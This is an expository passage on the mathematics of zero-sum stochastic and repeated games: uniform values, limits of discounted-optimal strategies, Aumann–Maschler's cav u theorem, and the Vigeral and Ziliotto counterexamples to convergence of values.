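The distance between two valuations is the largest difference between their weights at any stage. Two valuations can be close under this distance and still give the same stream different payoffs. For example, the n-stage mean and discounting at λ = 1/n are less than 1/n apart, but for large n, a stream that pays 1 for n stages and 0 afterwards is worth 1 under the first and about 0.63 under the second. All valuations with a first weight below δ lie within δ of one another. If the distance were instead the sum of the differences over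 all stages, continuity of the value would follow immediately, because nearby valuations would give similar payoffs to every stream.

An exactly optimal strategy can change discontinuously with w_1, the weight on the first stage. In one of Neyman's examples, a player chooses once between receiving 1 now and 0 ever after, which is worth w_1, and receiving 0 now and 1 ever after, which is worth 1 − w_1. The best choice switches at w_1 = 1/2. An ε-optimal player can avoid this jump by raising the probability of the first option steadily from 0 to 1 as w_1 goes from (1−ε)/2 to (1+ε)/2, because choosing the wrong option in this range loses at most ε.

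Neyman proves that in every finite zero-sum stochastic game, for each ε > 0, each player can assign an ε-optimal strategy to every impatient valuation so that the strategy varies uniformly continuously with the valuation. The same bound on how far strategies for nearby valuations can differ applies across the whole range of valuations, including the most patient. Each strategy is also ε-optimal for all valuations within some fixed distance δ of its own. The value of the game is also uniformly continuous in the valuation, which strengthens the convergence theorems of Bewley and Kohlberg and of Ziliotto for impatient valuations.

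Neyman begins the proof by adding the missing limits to the set of valuations. As n grows, the weights of the n-stage mean tend to 0 at every stage, so their limit has total weight 0 and is not a valuation. The enlarged set therefore contains all nonincreasing sequences of nonnegative weights with a sum of at most 1. The difference between 1 and this sum, β, is the weight that has moved to the infinitely distant future. Since w_t cannot exceed 1/t, late weights are uniformly small, and the enlarged set is compact, meaning that any collection of open sets that covers it includes finitely many that still cover it.

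Near each point of this set, one strategy works for all valuations. Player 1 first solves a finite game that ends at some stage t* and pays

Σ w_t g_t over the stages before t*, plus β v(s_{t*}),

where v is the uniform value. Player 1 plays optimally in this game until stage t*, then switches to a strategy of the Mertens–Neyman kind. Take the weights 1/2, 0, 0, ..., with β = 1/2, which describe a player who cares equally about the first payment and the distant future. In the Big Match, the finite game has rows (1, 0) and (1/4, 3/4). Player 1 plays T with probability 1/3 at the first stage and, if the game is still open, starts the Blackwell–Ferguson counter at the second.

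By compactness, finitely many of these strategies, σ_1 to σ_k, are enough for all valuations. To move smoothly between them, Neyman uses a partition of unity, which consists of continuous functions α_1(w) to α_k(w) that are nonnegative, add up to 1 and vanish outside their own neighbourhoods. For valuation w, player 1 draws a number j with probability α_j(w) before the game and follows σ_j throughout. Against any reply, the expected payoff is an average of payoffs that are each at least the value minus ε, so the mixture is also ε-optimal. Only the probabilities of drawing the k strategies depend on w, and they do so uniformly continuously.

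A Markov strategy is optimal for any single valuation, but the strategies in this construction may need to depend on the history. The very patient valuations all lie in one small neighbourhood, so a strategy that suits the whole neighbourhood must do well in every long game. No Markov strategy does this in the Big Match. Neyman explains that the history helps balance the valuations, because if payments so far have favoured some valuations in the neighbourhood, later play can make up for it under the others. Markov strategies suffice in one-player problems and in games with perfect information, where stationary strategies can take over at stage t*.

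A uniform value is also necessary. If both players had strategies nearly optimal throughout small neighbourhoods, in the stable sense that Neyman requires, their strategies for one very patient valuation would be good in all sufficiently long games, so the game would have a uniform value.

A limit strategy can therefore be good if ε is fixed first. As w_1 tends to 0, Neyman's ε-optimal strategies converge to a strategy that is η-optimal for all sufficiently patient valuations, for any η above ε. The limit is not unique, since it depends on the neighbourhoods and on the strategies chosen for them. Letting ε tend to 0 afterwards does not always give a good strategy. To get closer to 1/2 in the Big Match with the Blackwell–Ferguson counter, player 1 must start from a larger M. As M grows, the probability of T at any given stage tends to 0, so the limit is again to play B forever.

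## When limits of discounted strategies are optimal, 1966 to 2020

A Mertens–Neyman strategy works in every finite game, but it requires a player to track past payoffs. In some games this is unnecessary, because the limit of discounted-optimal stationary strategies is optimal for the average payoff. Whether the limit is optimal depends largely on how play moves among the states and whether that pattern changes abruptly in the limit.

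### Games with one recurrent class

When both players use stationary strategies, the state follows a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A recurrent class is a set of states that play never leaves and whose states are all visited again and again. All other states are transient, meaning that play eventually leaves them for good. Within a recurrent class, play spends a fixed long-run share of its stages in each state, so the average payoff is the same from every starting state in the class.

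Gillette's 1957 paper covered irreducible games, in which all the states form one recurrent class whatever stationary strategies the players use. In these games, both players have optimal stationary strategies for the average payoff. According to Vrieze, Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp gave an algorithm in 1966 that finds stationary strategies for these games within any given ε > 0 of optimal.

Vrieze derives the existence of optimal strategies from a limit theorem. Suppose that the discount rates λ_n tend to 0, that the stationary strategies x_n and y_n, optimal or not, converge to x and y, and that their discounted payoffs also converge. Then, from each starting state, the limit payoff is a weighted mean of the average payoffs that x and y produce in their recurrent classes.

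To prove this, let T_n be the matrix whose entry in row s and column s' is the share of the discounted weight that falls on stages in s' when play starts in s. If P_n is the matrix of transition probabilities, then

T_n = λ_n I + (1−λ_n) T_n P_n.

T_n converges along some subsequence to a matrix T, and the equation becomes T = TP, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under x and y. Each row of T is therefore an invariant distribution of the limit chain. It puts no weight on transient states and is a weighted average of the invariant distributions of the recurrent classes. Multiplying T by the stage payoffs gives the theorem.

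The theorem does not determine the weights, but if x and y produce only one recurrent class, its weight must be 1. Suppose every pair of stationary strategies in a game produces exactly one recurrent class, possibly with transient states. If x_n is optimal for player 1 at rate λ_n, it gives player 1 at least the discounted value against any stationary strategy y', so the limit strategy x gives player 1 an average payoff of at least the limit value against y'. Since player 2 has a stationary best reply to x, x is optimal. By the same argument, player 2's limit strategy is also optimal.

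A small change turns the Big Match into a game of this kind. Let the payoff from T repeat at the following stages, but after each of these let the original game restart with probability δ > 0. Play always returns to the open state, so there is only one recurrent class. From the open state the discounted value is still 1/2, and player 1's optimal probability of T is

D/(2D + 1 − λ), where D = λ + δ − λδ.

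As λ tends to 0, this probability tends to δ/(1+2δ), which is about 0.0098 for δ = 0.01. Playing T with that fixed probability guarantees player 1 an average of 1/2. Without restarts, the probability tends to 0, and the limit strategy no longer guarantees 1/2.

### How a recurrent class can split

Consider a Markov chain with two states, a and b, which pay 1 and 0. At each stage, play moves to the other state with probability ε. For positive ε the two states form one recurrent class, with an average payoff of 1/2. At ε = 0 each state is a class of its own, and the average payoff from a is 1. With discount rate λ, the payoff from a is

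1/2 + λ/(2λ + 4ε(1−λ)),

so its limit depends on how fast ε vanishes.

| Probability of switching | Limit of the discounted payoff from a | Average payoff from a in the limit chain |
|---|---|---|
| λ² | 1 | 1 |
| λ | 2/3 | 1 |
| √λ | 1/2 | 1 |

Most of the discounted weight falls within the first few multiples of 1/λ stages. Play switches many times in that period when ε = √λ, but hardly ever switches when ε = λ². The limit chain is the same in all three cases.

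Vrieze credits Paul Schweitzer with a condition, published in 1968, that rules this problem out. If the recurrent classes at each λ_n are the same as in the limit, the discounted payoff converges to the average payoff under the limit strategies. Renault's absorbing game violates the condition. For positive λ, optimal play eventually leaves the open state, but under the limit strategies, T and L, that state is a recurrent class with payoff 0. The limit value is 1 because all the weight in the limit is on the absorbing state that pays 1, but play never reaches that state under T and L.

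### States of greatest and least value

A strategy that is optimal for a small positive λ may do better in the long run than its limit. To see why, suppose each player uses a stationary strategy. The discounted payoff from state s, f(s), then equals λ times the expected payment plus (1−λ) times the expected value of f at the next state. If we average this equation over the long-run shares of time in the states, the average of f is the same now and one stage later, so the average payment equals the average of f.

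If player 2 uses a stationary strategy that is optimal at discount rate λ, the discounted payoff from each state s is at most v_λ(s), whatever player 1 does. The long-run payoff is then at most the largest of the values v_λ(s). So for every ε > 0, player 2 has a stationary strategy that is within ε of optimal from the states with the greatest limit value. Player 1 likewise has such a strategy from the states with the least limit value.

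If the limit value is the same from every state, each player can choose a small λ and use the corresponding discounted-optimal strategy forever. But *Limit Optimal Trajectories in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Sorin and Vigeral, 2019) gives an example where the limit of these strategies as λ goes to 0 is bad.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1* | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

The limit value is 1, both before and after absorption. At discount rate λ, player 1 plays T with probability p = √λ/(1+√λ). If player 1 keeps this p fixed forever, constant L leads to absorption with payoff 1, and constant R yields an average payoff of 1−p. As λ tends to 0, p does too, so the limit strategy always plays B, which earns 0 against L.

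The limit strategy x is optimal for player 1 from at least one of the states of greatest value, which is a weaker guarantee. Let y be player 2's best stationary reply to x. By the limit theorem, some weighted mean of the class payoffs under x and y is at least the greatest limit value, so at least one class has a payoff at least that large.

An example by Frank Thuijsman shows that stationary strategies may be useless in the other states of greatest value.

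| | State 1, L | State 1, R | State 2, L | State 2, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, go to 3 | 0, go to 4 | 1, go to 3 | 0, go to 1 |
| B | 0, stay | 0, go to 2 | 0, stay | 2, stay |

The payoff is 1 forever in state 3 and 0 forever in state 4. The limit value is 1 from states 1, 2 and 3, but from states 1 and 2 no stationary strategy of player 1 guarantees more than 0. Against such a strategy, player 2 plays L in each of these two states if player 1 never plays T there, and R otherwise. Play then either stays in a state where the players choose B and L, or keeps returning to state 1 until they choose T and R, which leads to state 4.

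Solving Shapley's equation for small λ shows why the discounted payoff does not reflect this weakness. Player 1's optimal probability of T is about √(λ/2) in state 1 and √(2λ) in state 2. If player 2 always plays R, player 1 receives about 2 per stage until play reaches state 4. That takes about 1/λ stages on average, so the payments of 2 carry half the discounted weight. The discounted payoff is therefore close to 1, but the long-run average is 0. Vrieze knew of no algorithm that identifies the states from which stationary strategies suffice.

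### When optimal stationary strategies exist

Both players have optimal stationary strategies exactly when three sets of equations have a solution, a result that Vrieze states without proof. The unknowns are numbers v(s), w_1(s) and w_2(s) for each state:

v(s) = val[Σ q(s'|s,i,j) v(s')],

v(s) + w_1(s) = val_1[g(s,i,j) + Σ q(s'|s,i,j) w_1(s')],

v(s) + w_2(s) = val_2[g(s,i,j) + Σ q(s'|s,i,j) w_2(s')].

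In val_1, player 1 may use only strategies that are optimal in the matrix game for v, while player 2 may use any strategy. In val_2, the restriction applies to player 2 instead. In any solution, v is the limit value.

Given a solution, playing optimally in the equation for w_1 is an optimal strategy for player 1. Under this strategy the expected v never falls, and w_1 has the same role as h in the average-payoff equation, so player 1's expected total over n stages is at least n times the initial v minus a constant independent of n. In the Big Match, v = 1/2 in the open state, and only B is optimal in the matrix game for v. The equation for w_1 would then require 1/2 + w_1 = min(w_1, 1 + w_1) = w_1, which is impossible.

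The expansion of v_λ gives a quicker test that works in only one direction. If it contains a fractional power of λ with an exponent below 1, the players cannot both have optimal stationary strategies. In Thuijsman's game, the value from state 1 falls short of 1 by about √(2λ), so at least one player has no such strategy. The absence of such a power does not guarantee that both players have one. From the open state, the Big Match has value 1/2 at every λ with or without restarts, but player 1 has an optimal stationary strategy only with restarts. Bewley and Kohlberg gave necessary and sufficient conditions in 1978, also based on Puiseux series, as Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze point out in *Optimality in different strategy classes in zero-sum stochastic games* (2002).

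Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (1998), in *Simplifying Optimal Strategies in Stochastic Games*, proved that a player with an optimal strategy but no optimal stationary strategy also has an optimal Markov strategy and, for every ε > 0, a stationary strategy within ε of optimal. In Sorin and Vigeral's example, player 1 can use the Markov strategy of playing T with probability 1/n at stage n. If player 2 plays L regularly, the chances of T meeting L add up and the game eventually ends with payoff 1. If player 2 rarely plays L, player 1 gets 1 from playing B at almost every stage.

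In Renault's absorbing game, player 1 has no optimal strategy of any kind. Player 2 can play L as long as player 1 plays T with probability 1, and switch to R at the first stage where player 1 plays B with positive probability. Player 1 then either receives 0 forever or is absorbed at 0 with positive probability.

The 2002 paper completes the comparison with a game that has two open states. The game's value is 1, and player 1 can come close to it by playing one action with probability about 1/(Kn) at stage n, for a large K, but every stationary strategy guarantees only 0. The table shows which kinds of strategy player 1 has in each game.

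| Game | Limit value | Optimal stationary | Optimal Markov | Near-optimal stationary | Near-optimal Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Match with restarts | 1/2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sorin and Vigeral's example | 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Renault's absorbing game | 1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Game with two open states | 1 | no | no | no | yes |
| Big Match | 1/2 | no | no | no | no |

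The limit of player 1's discounted-optimal strategies is a good strategy only in the Big Match with restarts. In each of the other games, it guarantees 0.

### Play on a scale of 1/λ stages

The limit strategy in the Big Match leaves out player 1's even chance of playing T at some point, so the limit of the whole course of play is more informative. After n stages, the share of the discounted weight that has passed is t = 1 − (1−λ)^n, so stage α/λ corresponds to about t = 1 − e^(−α). At λ = 0.001, half the weight has passed after 693 stages.

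Suppose that an absorbing game ends with probability about γλ at each stage. After n stages it is still open with probability about (1−λ)^(γn), which is (1−t)^γ. Sorin and Vigeral deduce that, up to time t, the expected weight of the stages in the open state is

(1 − (1−t)^(1+γ))/(1+γ).

The Big Match ends when player 1 plays T, which happens with probability λ/(1+λ) at each stage, so γ = 1 and the formula gives t − t²/2. Halfway through, the game is still open with probability 1/2, and over the whole game the open state receives half the weight.

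Near-optimal play does not always determine γ. In Sorin and Vigeral's example, if player 1 plays T with probability about √λ, player 2 can play L with probability about γ√λ for any fixed γ ≥ 0 and still be nearly optimal for small λ. The time of absorption depends on γ, but the payoff does not, because the stage payoff is about 1 both before and after absorption. More generally, Sorin and Vigeral prove that in finite absorbing games, if both players use stationary strategies whose distance from optimality vanishes with λ, the payoff up to time t tends to t times the limit value.

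With more than one open state, the probability of being in each state at a given time can have a more complicated formula. Suppose that T against R in a Big Match leads to a second Big Match, with payoffs 1 and −1, instead of ending the game at 0. The second game has value 0, so optimal play in the first does not change. At time t, play is in the second game with probability −(1−t)ln(1−t)/2. The logarithm appears even though polynomial conditions determine the value and the optimal strategies at each λ.

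Sorin, Xavier Venel and Vigeral conjectured in 2010 that a constant rate of payoff is possible under optimal play in a much larger class of games. The rate need not be constant in general, since Ehud Lehrer and Sorin had found a one-player problem with infinitely many states in which optimal play gives a high payoff in the first half and a low one in the second. Olivier Catoni, Miquel Oliu-Barton and Bruno Ziliotto proved the conjecture for finite stochastic games in *Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games*. For every ε > 0, if λ is small enough and both players use any optimal strategies, stationary or not, the expected discounted payoff up to time t is within ε of t·v_0(s), where s is the initial state and v_0(s) is its limit value. The same bound on λ works for all t and s.

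Their proof uses the value of the current state. By Shapley's equation, v_λ(s) equals the payoff up to time t plus 1−t times the expected value of the state at time t, up to an error that vanishes with λ. The payoff therefore accrues at a constant rate if the expected value of the current state remains v_0(s).

To show that it does, they differentiate v_λ. A small change in λ affects the value directly and through the players' strategies. The effects through the strategies vanish to first order, because neither player can gain by deviating. The remaining terms give

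discounted mean of v_λ over the states visited = v_λ(s) − λ(1−λ)·(slope of v_λ(s) in λ).

The Puiseux expansion implies that λ times the slope tends to 0, so for every starting state, the mean value of the states visited equals the initial value in the limit. A lemma on Markov chains extends this equality from the mean over the whole game to each time t. The argument applies first to optimal strategies with Puiseux series, and an auxiliary one-player problem extends it to all optimal strategies.

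The payoff need not be constant from the first stage. In an example of Bewley and Kohlberg, play starts in a state that pays 1 and can move back and forth between that state and one that pays 0. Play can also be absorbed, with payoff 1 from the first state and 0 from the second. The limit value is 1/2 from both states. Under optimal play, the probability per stage is about 2√λ for switching and about λ for absorption. At λ = 10^(−6), player 1 receives 1 per stage for about 500 stages on average before the first switch, but these stages carry only about 0.05 per cent of the total weight. Play then switches so often that the average payoff is close to 1/2 long before absorption becomes likely.

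The theorem holds only if both players play optimally. In the Big Match, suppose player 1 uses the discounted-optimal strategy while player 2 always plays L. The game then pays 0 until it is absorbed, and in the limit the probability that it has been absorbed at payoff 1 by time t is t. The cumulative payoff up to time t is t²/2 in the limit, which is below t/2 for all t strictly between 0 and 1. Halfway through, player 1 has received 1/8 instead of 1/4, and makes up the difference only in the second half.

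With infinitely many actions, near-optimal play need not produce a constant payoff, even in an absorbing game. In another example by Sorin and Vigeral, each player names 0 or 1/k at every stage, for some positive integer k, and the game pays 1 per stage until it ends. If both name the same number y, the game ends with payoff −1 with probability y. If they name different numbers and player 2's is y, it ends with payoff 0 with probability √y. The λ-discounted value is λ, so the limit value is 0.

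Now let both players always name 1/k, where k is 1/λ rounded down. If player 2 deviates, the game can no longer end at −1, so player 1's payoff is at least 0. If player 1 deviates, the game ends at 0 after about 1/√λ stages, too soon for player 1 to gain much. Both strategies are therefore nearly optimal for small λ. If neither player deviates, the payoff up to time t tends to t − t², which rises to 1/4 halfway through the game and returns to 0 at the end.

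## Hidden information and infinite action sets: limits proved and refuted, 1966 to 2019

The convergence theorem for finite stochastic games assumes that both players see the state and that each has finitely many actions. If either assumption fails, v_λ may have no limit. But v_λ still converges in some games with hidden information, and in the oldest class of these games the limit has a simple formula.

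### One informed player

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began to study repeated games with hidden information in 1966, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Chance draws one of several payoff matrices M_1, ..., M_K, with known probabilities p = (p_1, ..., p_K), and the players use that matrix at every stage. Only player 1 learns which matrix was drawn. Player 2 sees player 1's actions but not the payoffs. Player 1 can earn more immediately by using the information, but doing so reveals it to player 2.

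Let u(p) be the value of the averaged matrix Σ p_k M_k, which is what player 1 can secure per stage without using the information. *Repeated games of incomplete information with large sets of states* (2012) describes the game with this averaged matrix as one in which player 1 forgets the matrix. The concave hull of u, written cav u, is the smallest concave function nowhere below u. Aumann and Maschler proved that v_λ(p) tends to cav u(p) as λ tends to 0.

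The following pair of matrices shows why a hull appears.

| | First matrix, L | First, C | First, R | Second matrix, L | Second, C | Second, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If p is the probability of the first matrix, the payoff in the averaged game is 4p in column L and 4 − 4p in column C, whichever row player 1 chooses. In column R, the payoff is 4p − 2 for row T and 2 − 4p for row B. Player 1 should choose the row with the higher payoff in column R, so u(p) is the smallest of 4p, 4 − 4p and |4p − 2|.

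| p | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u(p) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cav u(p) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At even odds, player 1 gets 0 by hiding the information completely, and using it fully is no better in the long run. If player 1 always plays T in the first matrix and B in the second, the average payoff in the first stage is 2, but player 2 then knows the matrix and can answer with C or L, which keeps the payoff at 0 from then on.

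Player 1 does better by revealing part of the information. Player 1 can pick a row before the game and play it at every stage, choosing T with probability 3/4 if the first matrix is the true one and with probability 1/4 if the second is. When player 2 sees T, the probability of the first matrix rises from 1/2 to 3/4 by Bayes' rule, and row T gives an average payoff of 3, 1 or 1, depending on the column. When player 2 sees B, the probability falls to 1/4, and row B gives 1, 3 or 1. Player 1 therefore secures an average of at least 1 at every stage, including the first, so v_λ is at least 1 for every λ.

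The same device works for any number of matrices. If p is an average of beliefs p^1, p^2, ... with weights a_1, a_2, ..., player 1 can draw a signal s with probability a_s p^s_k / p_k when the true matrix is M_k. Signal s then has overall probability a_s and leads player 2 to the belief p^s. *Markov games with frequent actions and incomplete information* (2013) describes this splitting lemma as a measure of how far an informed player can manipulate the other's belief by a public announcement. Player 1 can guarantee at p the average, with weights a_s, of the amounts player 1 can guarantee at the beliefs p^s. The guaranteed amount is therefore concave in p, and since it is at least u, it is at least cav u.

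### How the uninformed player answers

Player 2 can compute the payoff of each pair of actions in every matrix, and can try to keep all these payoffs low at once. In the example at even odds, the target is a discounted payoff of at most about 1 in both matrices. Let S_1 be the sum, over the stages played so far, of the stage's weight times its payoff in the first matrix minus 1, so that each term is weight × (payoff − 1), and define S_2 likewise for the second matrix. If neither total is positive before a stage, player 2 can play any column. Otherwise, player 2 replaces any negative total by 0, rescales the two numbers to add up to 1, and treats them as the probabilities q and 1 − q of the two matrices. Player 2 then plays an optimal column of the averaged game, which is C if q is above 3/4, L if q is below 1/4, and R otherwise.

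Because u(q) is never above 1, the next change in (S_1, S_2) cannot point in the direction of the current excess. The squared length of the excess therefore grows by no more than the squared length of the change. Measured from the target, each stage pays (3, −1), (−1, 3), (1, −3) or (−3, 1), all with squared length 10, and the squared weights add up to

λ² + λ²(1−λ)² + λ²(1−λ)⁴ + ... = λ/(2−λ).

So whichever matrix is true, player 1's payoff exceeds 1 by at most √(10λ/(2−λ)). At λ = 0.01 the value lies between 1 and 1.23, and at λ = 0.0001 between 1 and 1.03.

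For a general p, player 2 needs one target m_k for each matrix, with Σ p_k m_k = cav u(p) and Σ q_k m_k ≥ u(q) for every q. Such targets exist because some plane touches the graph of a concave function at p and lies nowhere below it. The same calculation then gives

cav u(p) ≤ v_λ(p) ≤ cav u(p) + C√λ,

where the constant C depends on the size of the payoffs and the number of matrices.

Neither strategy requires knowing the horizon. Player 1's split is the same for every λ, and with equal weights player 2's rule works in every long game, so cav u(p) is also the uniform value. Player 2's rule is an instance of Blackwell's theory of approachability, which concerns games with vector payoffs. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) uses that theory to prove the theorem when the players see only signals about each other's actions. According to *A Primal Condition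 for Approachability with Partial Monitoring* (2013), Kohlberg implicitly relied on similar ideas in 1975 to construct an optimal strategy for the uninformed player.

*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends the cav u formula from average payoffs to payoffs that stay the same when finitely many stages change. The most that the informed player can guarantee is still cav u, with u redefined for the new payoff.

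### Information on both sides, and Mertens's conjectures

If each player has private information, revealing it is a decision for both. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1971 that v_λ and v_n still converge to the same limit. Let p describe player 1's information and q player 2's, and let u(p,q) again be the value when nobody uses any of it. The limit v is the only solution of

v = cav_p min(u, v) and v = vex_q max(u, v),

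where cav_p is the concave hull in p and vex_q is the largest convex function of q that is nowhere above the given one. In other words, player 1 can split p at no cost into beliefs where v is at most u, and player 2 can split q at no cost into beliefs where v is at least u. However, as *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) recalls, Aumann and Maschler had shown that the infinitely repeated game may have no value. There may then be no uniform value, even though the limit exists.

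Li, Langbort and Shamma (2017), in *An LP approach for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Repeated Bayesian Games*, show that for a fixed discount rate, a player can track how much of their own information they have revealed and a regret for each thing the opponent might know, instead of remembering the whole history. Each regret compares the payoff so far with what an optimal strategy should yield. The totals S_1 and S_2 above play a similar role.

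By the 1980s the two main families of repeated games, stochastic games and games with incomplete information, thus both had limit values. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1986, Mertens conjectured that this was a general fact. The model in question has finitely many states, actions and signals, and each player receives a private signal after every stage. Mertens's conjectures were that

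- v_λ and v_n always converge to a common limit, and
- if player 1 sees everything that player 2 sees, player 1 can guarantee that limit in all sufficiently long games, up to any small error.

Over the next decades, game theorists proved both statements for many special classes, including games in which the hidden state follows a Markov chain and games in which the better-informed player controls the state. A related conjecture was that a limit also exists when the players see the state but choose from infinite, compact action sets. This seemed natural because a game with many stages resembles a continuous-time game played over the interval from 0 to 1, so adding stages would only refine the approximation.

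### Vigeral's four-state game

Vigeral's *A Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Compact Action Sets and No Asymptotic Value* (2013) refuted the conjecture about compact action sets. Earlier theorems showed that absorbing games with compact action sets have a limit value, so a counterexample needs at least two open states. They also showed that v_λ must converge from at least two of a counterexample's starting states, so it needs at least four states in all. Vigeral therefore used two open states, "plus" with payoff 1 and "minus" with payoff −1, and two absorbing states with the same payoffs. The actions affect only the transitions.

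The construction starts from a finite game of this shape, a variant of Bewley and Kohlberg's game with two open states. In the plus state each player stays or quits. If exactly one quits, play moves to the minus state. If both quit, the game ends at 1 with probability a and otherwise remains in the plus state. The minus state works in the same way, except that the game ends at −1 with probability b. For small λ, both players quit with probability about √(λ/a) in the plus state and √(λ/b) in the minus state. As in Bewley and Kohlberg's game, absorption has a chance of about λ per stage and switching is far more frequent, so play spends the share √a/(√a+√b) of its time in the plus state. The limit value is therefore

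(√a − √b)/(√a + √b).

For a = 1 and b = 1/4, this is 1/3. A larger a makes it riskier for player 2 to try to leave the plus state, so player 2 tries less often and play stays there longer.

In a finite game a and b are constants. With intervals of actions they can depend on the actions, and the ratio a/b can swing back and forth forever as the actions tend to 0. To make this idea exact, Vigeral chose the values first and solved for the transitions. Each player names a number between 0 and 1/16, and the required values are

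s(λ) + √λ from the plus state and s(λ) − √λ from the minus state, with s(λ) = sin(ln λ)/16.

Vigeral also required that, when the discount rate is λ, a player who names λ should get a payoff that doesn't depend on the opponent's action. For each pair of actions i and j, applying these conditions at λ = i and λ = j gives two linear equations in each open state for the probabilities of switching and of absorption. The solutions lie between 0 and 1/2. They depend continuously on i and j, even at 0, where s has no limit, because s(λ) and λ times its slope stay bounded. The game therefore exists, and its discounted value keeps swinging between about −1/16 and 1/16 as λ falls to 0. During each swing from top to bottom, λ falls by a factor of e^π, about 23.

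For the n-stage values to follow v_λ, the slope of v_λ must be small compared with 1/λ. Replacing s by sin(ln(−ln λ))/16 achieves this, and then neither v_λ nor v_n converges. The swings become so slow that if one extreme occurs near λ = 10^(−10), the opposite one occurs near 10^(−231).

The square roots in this game make the transitions change infinitely fast at 0, but Vigeral argues that this does not cause the values to diverge. Renaming each action x as a power of x makes the transitions as smooth as one likes and leaves the values unchanged, but the infinitely many oscillations remain.

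### Ziliotto's game with public signals

Mertens's conjectures concern finite sets of actions, so Vigeral's game has no bearing on them. Ziliotto (2016; preprint 2013), in *Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, refuted both conjectures with a game that has seven states, two actions per player and two signals. The players see each other's actions and the payoffs, receive the same signals and never choose at the same time. They are uncertain only about part of the state.

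The payoff is 0 in one group of states, where player 1 decides, and 1 in another, where player 2 decides. Two further states are absorbing, one with each payoff. In the 0 group, player 1 wants to leave and can wait or quit. The group contains a safe state and a dangerous one. Quitting from the safe state takes play to the 1 group, but quitting from the dangerous state ends the game at 0. Play enters the group in the dangerous state. While player 1 waits, each stage produces one of two public signals with equal probability. A good signal halves the probability that the state is dangerous, while a bad signal returns that probability to 1. After n good signals in a row, quitting ends the game at 0 with probability 2^(−n), and such a run takes 2^(n+1) − 2 stages on average to occur. Reducing the risk to 1/64, for example, takes 126 stages on average.

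Player 2 faces the same problem in the 1 group, except that an extra state makes only every second good signal lower the risk. After 2m or 2m+1 good signals, the risk is 4^(−m). The waiting times are the same as for player 1, but player 2 is limited to the risks 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on.

Both players always hold the same belief about the state, so one can treat that belief as the state, and Shapley's equation still applies. The algebraic proof of convergence fails, because it needs a finite list of conditions and there are infinitely many beliefs. At each belief only one player has a choice, so both players have optimal pure strategies for each λ. These strategies amount to choosing a risk at which to quit.

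Suppose that player 1 quits at risk r_1 and player 2 at risk r_2. Let f_1 be the probability 1 − r_1 of quitting safely times the expected discount (1−λ)^T over the T stages that player 1 spends in the 0 group, and define f_2 in the same way. If V is the payoff on entering the 1 group and W the payoff on entering the 0 group, then

W = f_1 V and 1 − V = f_2 (1 − W),

which gives Ziliotto's reduced payoff

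V = (1 − f_2)/(1 − f_1 f_2).

V rises with f_1 and falls with f_2, so each player should maximise their own f, whatever the other does.

A risk of r takes about 2/r stages to reach, so for small λ and r

1 − f ≈ r + 2λ/r.

Here r is the risk in quitting and 2λ/r is the loss from waiting. Their sum is smallest at r = √(2λ), where it equals 2√(2λ). Player 1 can take exactly this risk when √(2λ) is a power of 1/2, but player 2 can do so only when it is a power of 1/4.

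- Let λ = 16^(−m)/2. Then √(2λ) = 4^(−m), and both players can use the ideal risk. They have the same f, so V = 1/(1+f), which tends to 1/2.
- Let λ = 16^(−m)/8. Then √(2λ) = 4^(−m)/2, which is available to player 1 only. Player 2 must accept twice or half the ideal risk, and in both cases the sum is (2 + 1/2)√(2λ). So V tends to (5/2)/(2 + 5/2) = 5/9.

The exact formula for f gives the following values.

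| Discount rate | Player 1's risk | Player 2's risk | Value on entering the 1 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8,192 | 1/64 | 1/64 | 0.508 |
| 1/32,768 | 1/128 | 1/256 | 0.559 |
| 1/131,072 | 1/256 | 1/256 | 0.502 |
| 1/524,288 | 1/512 | 1/1,024 | 0.556 |

The cycle repeats each time λ falls by a factor of 16, so v_λ has no limit. Since player 1 knows everything that player 2 knows, this refutes both conjectures.

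The optimal strategies converge, although the values do not. At any belief that gives the dangerous state positive probability, a sufficiently patient player waits, so the limit strategy is to wait forever. Under this strategy, player 1 gets 0 once play is in the 0 group, and player 2 pays 1 per stage in the 1 group. As in the Big Match, the limit strategy omits a rare but essential action, but here there is also no limit value for it to achieve.

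Ziliotto also widened the gaps between the available risks, to powers of 2^(−r) for player 1 and 4^(−r) for player 2, where r is a whole number. The upper limit along the corresponding sequence is then

(2^r + 2^(−r))/(2^r + 2^(−r) + 2),

which is 5/9 for r = 1 and about 0.94 for r = 5. The swings in v_λ are larger but also slower, and for large r Ziliotto used this slowness to prove that v_n does not converge either.

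Public signals are not essential. In another version, the players see only each other's actions, and their own random choices replace the coin tosses. In yet another, one player sees the state and the other receives no signals about it.

Whether a limit value exists can depend on the length of a stage. In *Limit Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration*, Novikov (2024) lets the players act every h units of time, with payoffs and the chances of leaving a state proportional to h. In a game with public signals similar to Ziliotto's, there is no limit value for h = 1, but there is one if h tends to 0 first and λ afterwards. This is probably because beliefs then move in very small steps, which closes the gaps between the available risks. In finite games where the players see the state, the two limits are the same.

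### When oscillation is impossible

The values in Vigeral's and Ziliotto's games fail to converge for the same reason. Each player wants to leave a bad state and must balance the loss from waiting, which is λ times the length of the wait, against the risk of absorption. The best compromise is of order √λ, so as λ falls, optimal play depends on the rules of the game at ever smaller scales. If the rules look different at each scale, the best response keeps changing in relative terms, and so does the value. In a finite game with observed states, however, a player can choose any small probability and the transitions are linear in the probabilities, so nothing new appears at small scales.

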